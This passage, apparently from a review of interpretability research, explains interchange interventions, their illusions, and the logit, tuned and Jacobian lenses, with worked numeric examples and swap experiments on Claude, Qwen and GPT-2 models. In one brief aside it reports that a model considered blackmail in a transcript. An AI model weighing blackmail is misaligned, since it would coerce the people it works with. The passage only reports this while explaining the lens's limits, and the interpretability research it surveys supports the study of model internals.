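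For example, let R have the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and let Π keep the first coordinate. A base state of (5, 0) rotates to (3, −4), and a source state of (0, 5) rotates to (4, 3). Replacing the base's first rotated coordinate with the source's gives (4, −4), which rotates back to (5.6, 0.8).

Gradient descent adjusts R, with the model's own weights fixed, so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs of texts for which the swap produces the algorithm's answer. In the original method, researchers choose the number of swapped coordinates by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that choice with a learned mask.

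Even a perfect score can mislead about what the coordinates represent. *Finding Alignments* reports perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog"). Further analysis found that the supposed representation of entailment split into representations of the individual words, though the one for equality did not.

### Dormant pathways

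Neither text produces the edited state (5.6, 0.8) in the example, and perhaps no text would. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues describe how a swap can succeed for this reason alone.

Suppose that two numbers in a hidden state behave as follows. The first is 1 for texts about Rome and −1 for texts about Paris, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every text, but if it were ever 1, the model would answer "Rome". The model gets its usual answers from other numbers. Now swap the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) from a Rome text into a Paris text. The base (−1, 0) has a dot product of −0.71 with v and the source (1, 0) has one of 0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 times v:

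h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the model answers "Rome". It uses neither number when it processes ordinary text, but this result makes it look as if the model stores the city along v. Swapping the numbers one at a time would reveal the problem, since the model ignores the first number and the second is the same in both texts. Makelov and colleagues also demonstrate the illusion for larger subspaces on the task with two names.

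According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Parasite Features*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with an edit that relies on parts of the state that normally have no effect. That seems fair if the aim is to control the model, but a pathway that ordinary text never activates is not good evidence of what the model does with ordinary text.

### Any algorithm in any network

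A rotation can find only variables that occupy a linear subspace. Since some features in neural networks seem to be nonlinear, it is natural to allow more flexible maps in place of R. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, one can match any algorithm to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
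2. Different inputs give different hidden states in every layer.
3. In every layer, some hidden state would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why this is possible. The hidden state identifies the text, so a sufficiently complex map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. Some state produces each output, so the map can turn the swapped combination into a state that gives the required answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation itself, like the powerful probe in the lamp example.

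The experiments went further than the theorem, since the maps succeeded even on networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on the two-name task, which only the two largest sizes learned. Flexible maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored close to 100 percent throughout the model's training. Linear maps came close to 100 percent only when the model was fully trained, and their scores tracked its performance on the task.

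The choice of map also affects where a variable seems to be. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, but flexible maps scored almost perfectly in all three. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself determine where a network represents each variable. Many algorithms can also fit the same network, a finding Sutter and colleagues attribute to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

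This is the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, while unrestricted maps can find almost anything, and there is no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. A causal test therefore needs an assumption about how the network represents information. Researchers had faced the same choice with probes and, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never settled it.

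### Linear maps, new texts and older philosophy

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the feature is linear. But *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose one direction in a model separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can tie the two together, so that a swap between "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" changes "is" to "are". The usual test would then indicate that the model makes verbs agree with the subject's gender, which no competent model of English does. Unlike in the Rome example, the model normally uses the direction that changes the output, so looking for dormant pathways wouldn't expose the mistake. The paper reports such false features in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using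 linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

Testing on unfamiliar material helps more. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. A map that had found a variable recording which name is repeated should work with any names. However, a map could also pass this test by learning the task in a general way. Even the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that they had learned part of the task. Random-weight models and control tasks with arbitrary labels, both also used in probing, can help detect this.

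Philosophers faced a similar problem long before language models. An early proposal held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts how a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this was too permissive. David Chalmers responded by requiring the causal relations among the system's parts to match as well. Interventions test for such relations, but the theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if any map is allowed. Geiger and colleagues argue that these questions are most usefully approached through generalization and prediction. On this view, the failure on new names counts against Sutter and colleagues' maps, but causal tests still have value.

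By that standard, Feng and Steinhardt's labels are good evidence that the model uses the information, because they worked across tasks. The Othello edits are too, because they worked even on impossible boards. A rotation is much weaker evidence that the model uses the variable if it was trained to maximize successful swaps and tested only on similar sentences.

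## Reading hidden states through the model's own vocabulary

Vocabulary readouts, usually called lenses, compare a model's output word vectors with hidden states from earlier layers and return a ranked list of tokens. The model itself compares these vectors only with its last hidden state. A lens doesn't require a researcher to choose in advance what to look for, whereas a probe can find only the property in its training labels and a rotation can find only the variable that a researcher has proposed.

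### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest version, the logit lens, comes from a 2020 online post by a writer called nostalgebraist. It skips all the layers after the one that produced the hidden state h:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling step the model applies just before it. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream. This approximation is reasonable near the end of the network, where the remaining layers add little.

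*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to a 34-layer Gemma model as it processes the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists findings from such readouts, including that predictions improve gradually from layer to layer and that multilingual models pass through something close to English before they produce another language.

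The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. Suppose the output word vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "not", but a middle layer represents spiders along (0, 1), and later layers swap the two entries. A middle state of (0, 2) is then entirely about spiders, yet the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 and "not" a score of 2. Real models have this problem to varying degrees. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Nora Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states differ more the further apart their layers are, and that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

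Belrose and colleagues' answer, in 2023, was the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b until the result is as close as possible to the model's actual output. In the example, training could produce an A that swaps the two entries. But training favors any correction that brings the result closer to the output, including one that predicts what the later layers will compute.

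*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, includes a prompt with the answer "red", which the model has to reach by way of Mars. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the network onwards and never ranks "Mars" first. In the early layers, the matrix A is close to the identity, so the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens only because of the bias b, which is the same for every text.

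### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues proposed a correction that isn't trained to predict anything. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives from which Hernandez and colleagues had derived their relation maps. Here each table relates the hidden state at layer l and position t to the final state at position t′, and the J-lens averages these tables:

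J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)

The average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. The resulting matrix stands in for all the layers that remain:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

If J_l is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the invented example, J_l has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), and "spider" comes first. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.)

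The Jacobian is averaged over many texts because the Jacobian for a single text mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever the model is doing with the concept in that text. A concept that tends to make the model say "spider" in many unrelated texts is verbalizable in this general sense.

One can also apply the correction to the word vectors instead of the hidden state. If u is a token's output word vector, then

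u · (J_l h) = (J_lᵀ u) · h

The vector v = J_lᵀ u is the token's J-lens vector at that layer. "Spider" has the output word vector (1, 0) and the J-lens vector (0, 1), the direction the middle layer uses. The method therefore builds a new table of static word vectors for each layer, and only h depends on the current text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds that v is the direction in which a small change to h raises the token's score fastest, averaged over texts.

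The formula for v leaves out the rescaling step, which multiplies each entry by a learned constant and divides the whole vector by its overall size (*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, 2026). v can include the learned constants. The division doesn't change the ranking of tokens because it divides every token's score by the same number.

On the spider text, the J-lens lists "spiders" from layer 21 of the Gemma model and ranks it first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything relevant. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives a starker example. Its text describes a boot striking a sphere without using the word "ball" or naming the sport. In a middle layer, the J-lens gives the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens's most probable tokens are punctuation fragments at about 0.001.

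### Why a derivative and a regression differ

The tuned lens and the J-lens both replace the later layers with a matrix, but they give very different lists. Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Othello model, explains why in his part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts. The tuned lens uses a regression, which gives the best guess about the final state when the current one contains, say, basketball. That guess includes everything the later layers usually compute from basketball. The J-lens uses a derivative, which gives the effect of adding an amount of basketball too small to set off that further processing.

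A small invented case shows how this works. Suppose one entry s of the hidden state is 1 in texts about spiders and 0 in all others, and that one text in a hundred is about spiders. The later layers pass s on unchanged, where it raises the score of "spider". They also compute a number that raises the score of "eight":

e = max(0, 2s − 1)

Like s, e is 1 in texts about spiders and 0 elsewhere, so a regression finds that e = s and gives "eight" the same score as "spider". The derivative of e with respect to s is 2 in texts about spiders and 0 in the others, where a tiny change to s isn't enough to cross the threshold. Its average across all the texts is 0.02. The derivative of s with respect to itself is always 1, so the J-lens puts "spider" far ahead of "eight". The averaging matters as much as the tiny change, because in a text about spiders the derivative alone would put "eight" first.

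Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that there is a case in which the difference disappears. Let f be the function that turns a hidden state into the average of the present and later final states. If hidden states follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, then under mild conditions

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

and the right-hand side is the slope that a least-squares regression would find. For a single number x with mean 0 and variance 1, and f(x) = x³, the average derivative is 3 times the average of x², which is 3. The regression slope is the average of x⁴, which is also 3. The spider entry is nowhere near normally distributed, so the two can be far apart.

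Yan and colleagues treat any departure from the normally distributed case as error. This error grows with the distance between a layer and the output, and they think this is why the J-lens works badly in early layers. If Nanda is right, though, some of what they call error makes the J-lens useful, because a lens that matched the regression exactly would also include what later layers compute. Even for normally distributed states, the theorem doesn't make the J-lens equivalent to the tuned lens, because the tuned lens is trained on the model's current prediction and the J-lens also counts later positions.

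Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are notoriously far from normal, with a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They ask instead which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

‖J v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the effect is similar at different later positions, and ρ_c is high if it is similar in different texts. If a change along v pushes the final state by (1, 0) in half of all texts and by (−1, 0) in the other half, the effects average to zero, however large they are. The topic of a document should survive the averaging over positions, since it changes little from one word to the next, while a word's type changes too quickly. So the J-lens favours stable information whose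 effect doesn't depend much on context. Ostrow and colleagues checked the theory on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where they could predict which directions the lens would favour.

### How the lenses compare

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the model's next token. A lens recovers the concept at k if the concept is among its top k tokens in at least one layer. The score combines the results for many values of k and is 1 if the concept always ranks first.

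The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for facts that need several steps and for associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last, and on associations and rhymes it recovered almost nothing. It is trained to predict the next token, which in those two sets is a full stop or a line break at the tested position, so that is what it outputs.

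For facts that take several steps to work out, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept from the hidden state also changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing either other lens's vector for that concept. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, since they aren't trying to predict the output, but the ranking does depend on the task, and each method does best on the one it was designed for.

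The J-lens differs from the logit lens by correcting for the change of coordinates and by counting later tokens as well as the next one. Nanda thinks the later tokens account for most of the improvement. After "Michael Jordan", "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well appear later, so its vector should line up with whatever the model has recalled about him. According to Nanda, the paper's tests show that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the results of the same tests as fairly consistent across versions. Nanda also reports their impression that the restricted version is clearly better than the logit lens in earlier layers. The scores would not reflect this advantage if the concept is still present in later layers, where both lenses can find it.

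Yan and colleagues ran a partial check on another model, Qwen3-8B. They measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total effect. They then built J-lenses from selected pairs only. The recall score in the table is how often the intermediate concept appears among the top ten tokens, over all layers and positions. The last column gives the number of consecutive final layers at which the next token already ranks first. Both are averages over the six task types.

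| Position pairs used | Recall of intermediate concepts | Layers that show the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Using only the effect of each position on itself lowers recall by about 9 percent, and using only the effects on later positions lowers it by about 20 percent. On this measure, later tokens help, but most of the recall doesn't depend on them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the table doesn't include the logit lens and the score isn't the one Gurnee and colleagues used. Yan and colleagues also describe their work as unfinished. Averaging only the strongest 20 percent of pairs does better than averaging all of them, so much of the full average is probably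 noise.

The method beat both older lenses with as few as 10 texts instead of 1,000. Nanda and two junior researchers built a version for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts. Of the six types of task, they count translation, misspellings and associations as successful replications, but rhymes and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model is weaker or because they made mistakes.

### Swapping two words in a hidden state

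J-lens vectors can also be used to edit a hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another, such as soccer for rugby, and leave the rest of the state alone. Write v_s for the J-lens vector of the word to be replaced, v_t for that of its replacement, and V for the matrix that has these two vectors as its columns. The edit is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where c holds the two coordinates of h along v_s and v_t, and σ exchanges them.

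Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3, 0.8, 2). The coordinates are the amounts of v_s and v_t that add up to the part of h in their plane, which is (3, 0.8, 0). Only v_t has a second entry, so its amount must be 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. That contributes 0.6 to the first entry, and v_s has to supply the other 2.4. The coordinates are therefore (2.4, 1). Exchanging them means taking away 1.4 of v_s and adding 1.4 of v_t:

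h′ = (3, 0.8, 2) − 1.4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.44, 1.92, 2)

The third entry, which has nothing to do with either word, stays at 2.

A word's score can differ from its coordinate. The coordinate of v_t is 1, but its score, the dot product of h and v_t, is 2.44. The dot product of v_s and v_t is 0.6, so the 2.4 units of v_s in h add 1.44 to the score for v_t. A word can therefore rank high in a readout mainly because the state contains a related word.

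The overlap is also why the edit uses coordinates rather than scores. Swapping the coordinates changes the scores from 3 for v_s and 2.44 for v_t to 2.44 and 3. If the edit used the scores as the amounts to exchange, it would subtract only 0.56 of v_s and add 0.56 of v_t. The new scores would be about 2.78 and 2.66, so the original word would still have the higher score.

Each J-lens vector is defined as a direction that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, so it's no surprise if the model says "rugby" after the vector for "rugby" is swapped in. A swap is more informative when it changes an answer that is neither of the two swapped words. Gurnee and colleagues use swaps this way to study reasoning.

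### The J-space

A model has many more tokens than its hidden states have entries. The J-lens vectors at one layer therefore typically span the whole space of hidden states, so one can write any state as a weighted sum of them in many ways. To make such sums meaningful, Gurnee and colleagues allow at most k J-lens vectors in each (usually k = 25) and no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all sums that meet these limits, and the J-space component of a hidden state is the nearest point in that set.

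If v_s and v_t were the only J-lens vectors and k were 2, the J-space component of (3, 0.8, 2) would be (3, 0.8, 0), since both amounts are positive, and it would account for 71 percent of the state's squared length. In the models Gurnee and colleagues studied, the J-space component never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance of the hidden states.

The J-space isn't a vector space, because adding two of its members, each built from 25 J-lens vectors, can give a vector that needs 50, which is over the limit of 25. That limit is an estimate of how many concepts are active at once. *J-Space* explains that the researchers arrived at it by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction did.

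The J-space can be important despite its low share of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the J-lens favours can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the output, not by how much the hidden states vary along them.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

The J-lens can name a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. When a model considered blackmail in one transcript, the J-lens listed the fragments "black" and "ext", and for photosynthesis it listed only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that end just before the word, and averaged the model's hidden states at that point. They then subtracted the average for all words and multiplied the result by the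 inverse covariance matrix, as in the regression formula above. The template lens lists "blackmail", but because it is close to a regression, it tends to give the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

Vocabularies also differ between models. Qwen's includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. Nanda and his co-workers found tokens meaning "what does this mean" near the top of the readout for puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous texts. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same thing but have no token that could reveal it.

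A ranked list of tokens also leaves out binding labels like those Feng and Steinhardt found. A reader can guess how "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related, but a list of two people and two cities doesn't show who lives where. Methods that turn hidden states into sentences can express such relations, but with a greater risk of fabricated details.

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the average Jacobian is too crude so far from the output. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a refinement by Camila Blank and others that produces fewer irrelevant tokens and reveals some concepts in earlier layers than the original lens does. This is some evidence that the original lens causes part of the noise.

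Even in the middle layers, some lists make no sense to a human reader, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. Lists that only seem to make sense may be a worse problem. The lens always returns a ranked list, and a reader who knows the text is about spiders will notice "spider" at rank four and pass over the three words above it. *J-Space* makes a similar point about its own example. The six sets of prompts avoid this problem by fixing the expected word beforehand, but someone who scans thousands of lists for anything suspicious has no expected word to check against, and Nanda expects many false positives.

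Some words may also rank high for reasons unrelated to the text. A token with an unusually long output vector, for instance, can get extreme scores in any context. Nanda suspects this is partly why English words appear so often in readouts for texts in other languages.

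## Whether the words read out are steps in the model's reasoning

When a model has to say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. The model may first work out that the animal is a spider and then look up the number of legs. But the word could also be a by-product of the mention of webs that the model doesn't use to get the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that such words are steps in the model's reasoning. They claim that J-space, the small part of a hidden state that a few J-lens vectors can account for, holds the concepts a model can report and reason with.

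### Naming a sport

The simplest experiments test what a model reports. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, the J-lens listed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, using only replacements that weren't already among the model's ten most likely answers.

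Since J-lens vectors are defined by their effect on what the model says, Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each concept without the lens. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into the part that 16 J-lens vectors could account for and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part scaled to the same size.

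| Vectors used for the swap | Share of the concept vector's variance | Replacement among the top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

Even the remainder's 5 percent seems to depend on J-space, because it fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run. Holding them there stops later layers from adding the concept back into J-space.

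The J-space part has 6.5 percent of the vector's variance and so only about a quarter of the vector's length. Scaling both parts to the same size therefore enlarges the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison shows that J-space directions affect the answer far more than the remainder does at equal size, but not how much each part contributes at its usual size.

Another experiment tested whether a J-lens vector simply makes the model say a word regardless of context. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it detected. They also added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the hidden states of the user's message. The model named the added concept in most trials, but only at the point in its reply where it was reporting the thought.

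### Nine, then seven

Reasoning also involves concepts that never appear in the model's output. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens listed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it listed the rest of "crookedly".

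Neither "nine" nor "seven" appears in the instruction or the copied sentence, so the lens wasn't just repeating words from the text. Such repetition is a risk in similar tests where the instruction names the concept to think about. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. A concept also appears more often when the model is told to ignore it than when it isn't mentioned, though less often than when the model is told to think about it.

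A longer calculation shows the steps more clearly. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In the readout, 21 reached first place about 71 percent of the way through the network, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Nanda finds this persuasive, partly because the steps appeared at the same depths with vectors built from simple differences between average hidden states, and an artefact of the lens would probably not show up with a different method.

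The numbers appear in the order expected from a calculation, but a readout alone can't show that later layers use them. In the copying task, the model didn't have to give the result.

### Swapping the middle step

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the unspoken step by swapping it for another. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model gave the number of legs as 6 instead of 8. They then repeated the test on 50 factual questions that each require one unspoken step, choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the most likely one in 70 percent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

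Some individual cases are stronger evidence than the factual questions. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens listed "fight" at the start of that second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The edit also changed the word before the rhyme from "coming" to "morning", as one would expect if the model had planned the rhyme and chosen words to lead up to it.

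In another case, the prompt listed earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and told the model that the last result had made it happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens listed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these words between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both.

A step in reasoning should also be usable for more than one purpose. The same edit, swapping "France" for "China", changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The researchers tried such swaps in 192 trials, using 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It failed mostly where the original word's vector was already weak in the hidden state before the swap. It worked best for countries and worst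 for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for the number words.

### France, Paris and a shared direction

The swaps on factual questions have a rival explanation that doesn't involve any middle step. Suppose that J-lens vectors, like the static vectors in the parallelogram rule, are sums of parts:

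France = French + country
Paris = French + capital
Japan = Japanese + country
Tokyo = Japanese + capital

A model could then complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" without first identifying France. The word "champagne" would supply the French part, "capital city" would supply the capital part, and the sum would be Paris.

The swap formula adds a multiple of the replacement's vector minus the original's. For France and Japan, this difference is

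(Japanese + country) − (French + country) = Japanese − French

For Paris and Tokyo it is also Japanese − French. Both swaps would therefore push the hidden state along the same line and should work about equally well at any given layer. The apparent edit to the middle step would then be an edit to the answer. In a simpler version of this objection, the vectors for "spider" and "ant" might overlap with those for "8" and "6", so swapping in "ant" would also add some of the vector for "6".

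If the model takes two steps, swapping "France" should work only until the model has used it to find Paris, and swapping "Paris" should work only once Paris is in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Nanda, who raised the "Frenchness" explanation, thinks this result makes that explanation unlikely.

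The evidence is good but incomplete. The comparison includes only trials in which the swap succeeded, and the shared direction may still be the right explanation for some individual questions, which a median would not show. But the rhyme and the choice between A and B don't depend on this comparison, because it is hard to see what part "fight" would share with "coming", or "repeat" with "A". Nanda says he has no good alternative explanation for the A and B case.

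### Tests on other models

The results on Qwen 3.6 27B are less clear. Nanda and his colleagues found a weak positive effect when they swapped the words the model was about to report, and had moderate success when they told the model to hold a concept in mind. Both the readouts and the swaps worked in the translation tasks.

On factual questions with a middle step, swapping that step at first seemed to work, though weakly. But a closer look showed that swapping the answer worked better throughout. For some of the prompts examined, the two swaps were about equally effective, as the rival explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris that really do differ by a simple offset. He may be right, but he proposed this after seeing the result, and testing it would take harder questions. For Qwen, the shared direction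 could still explain the factual swaps.

An online post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers on one measure. The J-lens ranked the correct answer below 11,000th place in the first layer listed and gave it a single-digit rank only in the last, where the logit lens was nearly perfect. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

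Part of this agrees with the original study, in which the J-lens rarely listed the model's next token in the early layers and became much better at it only in the last few. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a task where its own theory predicts it should do better. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and may do little silent reasoning for a lens to find. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have an equally rich J-space, a less reliable one or none.

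Outsiders can now check this themselves. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced in July that the interpretability site Neuronpedia had made the lens available for 12 models, including versions of Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen.

### How much the method builds in

Some of the findings about what the model reports, including part of the gap between 59 and 5 percent in the first table, follow from how the lens works. The split puts whatever matches the J-lens vectors into one part, which partly explains why the other part is bad at making the model produce the word.

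Gurnee and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and took this as evidence that many parts of the model read from J-space. Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, similarly argue that a method that looks for directions with large effects on the output should be expected to find directions with large effects inside the network, even if those directions have nothing else in common.

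The results on silent reasoning go further, because the definition doesn't guarantee that the vector for a middle step will change a different word in the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also repeated those swaps with vectors built without the lens. For a middle step such as China, they averaged the hidden states for prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it. They then subtracted the average over all middle steps. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the resulting vector's variance. The table gives the results for 90 prompts.

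| Vectors used for the swap | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The remainder had a much larger effect here than in the reporting test, so the division is less sharp for reasoning. Most of that effect disappeared when the concept couldn't re-enter J-space, which suggests that later layers normally put the concept back there before using it.

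The best evidence that the result isn't purely built into the vectors' definition may come from a test inspired by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as the definition would suggest. Removing it in earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail to avoid the name about five times as often, according to Dehaene and Naccache. If the vector only pushed the model towards saying "France", removing it should have made the name easier to avoid. In those earlier layers, the model seems to need the representation to avoid the name.

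### Continuing in Spanish

If J-space holds steps in reasoning, a model whose J-space has been edited should still be able to do tasks that don't need such steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that didn't name the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states of the question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
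| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question on almost every trial and left the last two tasks largely unaffected. *J-Space* interprets this to mean that the model uses the same fact through two routes, one for processing language automatically and one for reporting the fact and reasoning about it, and that the swap disrupts only the second.

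The model could have imitated the Spanish words in the passage, because the researchers edited the hidden states only for the question. The result shows that the model can continue in Spanish without the edited representation, but it doesn't show what the model uses instead.

A second experiment has a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks at roughly the right width, so it must track how many characters are in a line. During this task, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The results were similar across 11 texts.

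The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text barely changed, but translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below the level of an unedited Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, probably because a written step does the same job as a step in J-space.

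### Why an absent word proves little

The line-break experiment is a clear case of a model using information that the J-lens doesn't show. The same happened with grammar. When a passage called for an adjective, the model correctly supplied "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked it what part of speech came next.

Much of what a model represents may lie outside J-space. Most of the directions that sparse autoencoders find are only weakly related to J-lens vectors, and many of those represent syntax or low-level bookkeeping. The J-lens can also miss a concept because no single token names it or because it matters only in the noisy early layers.

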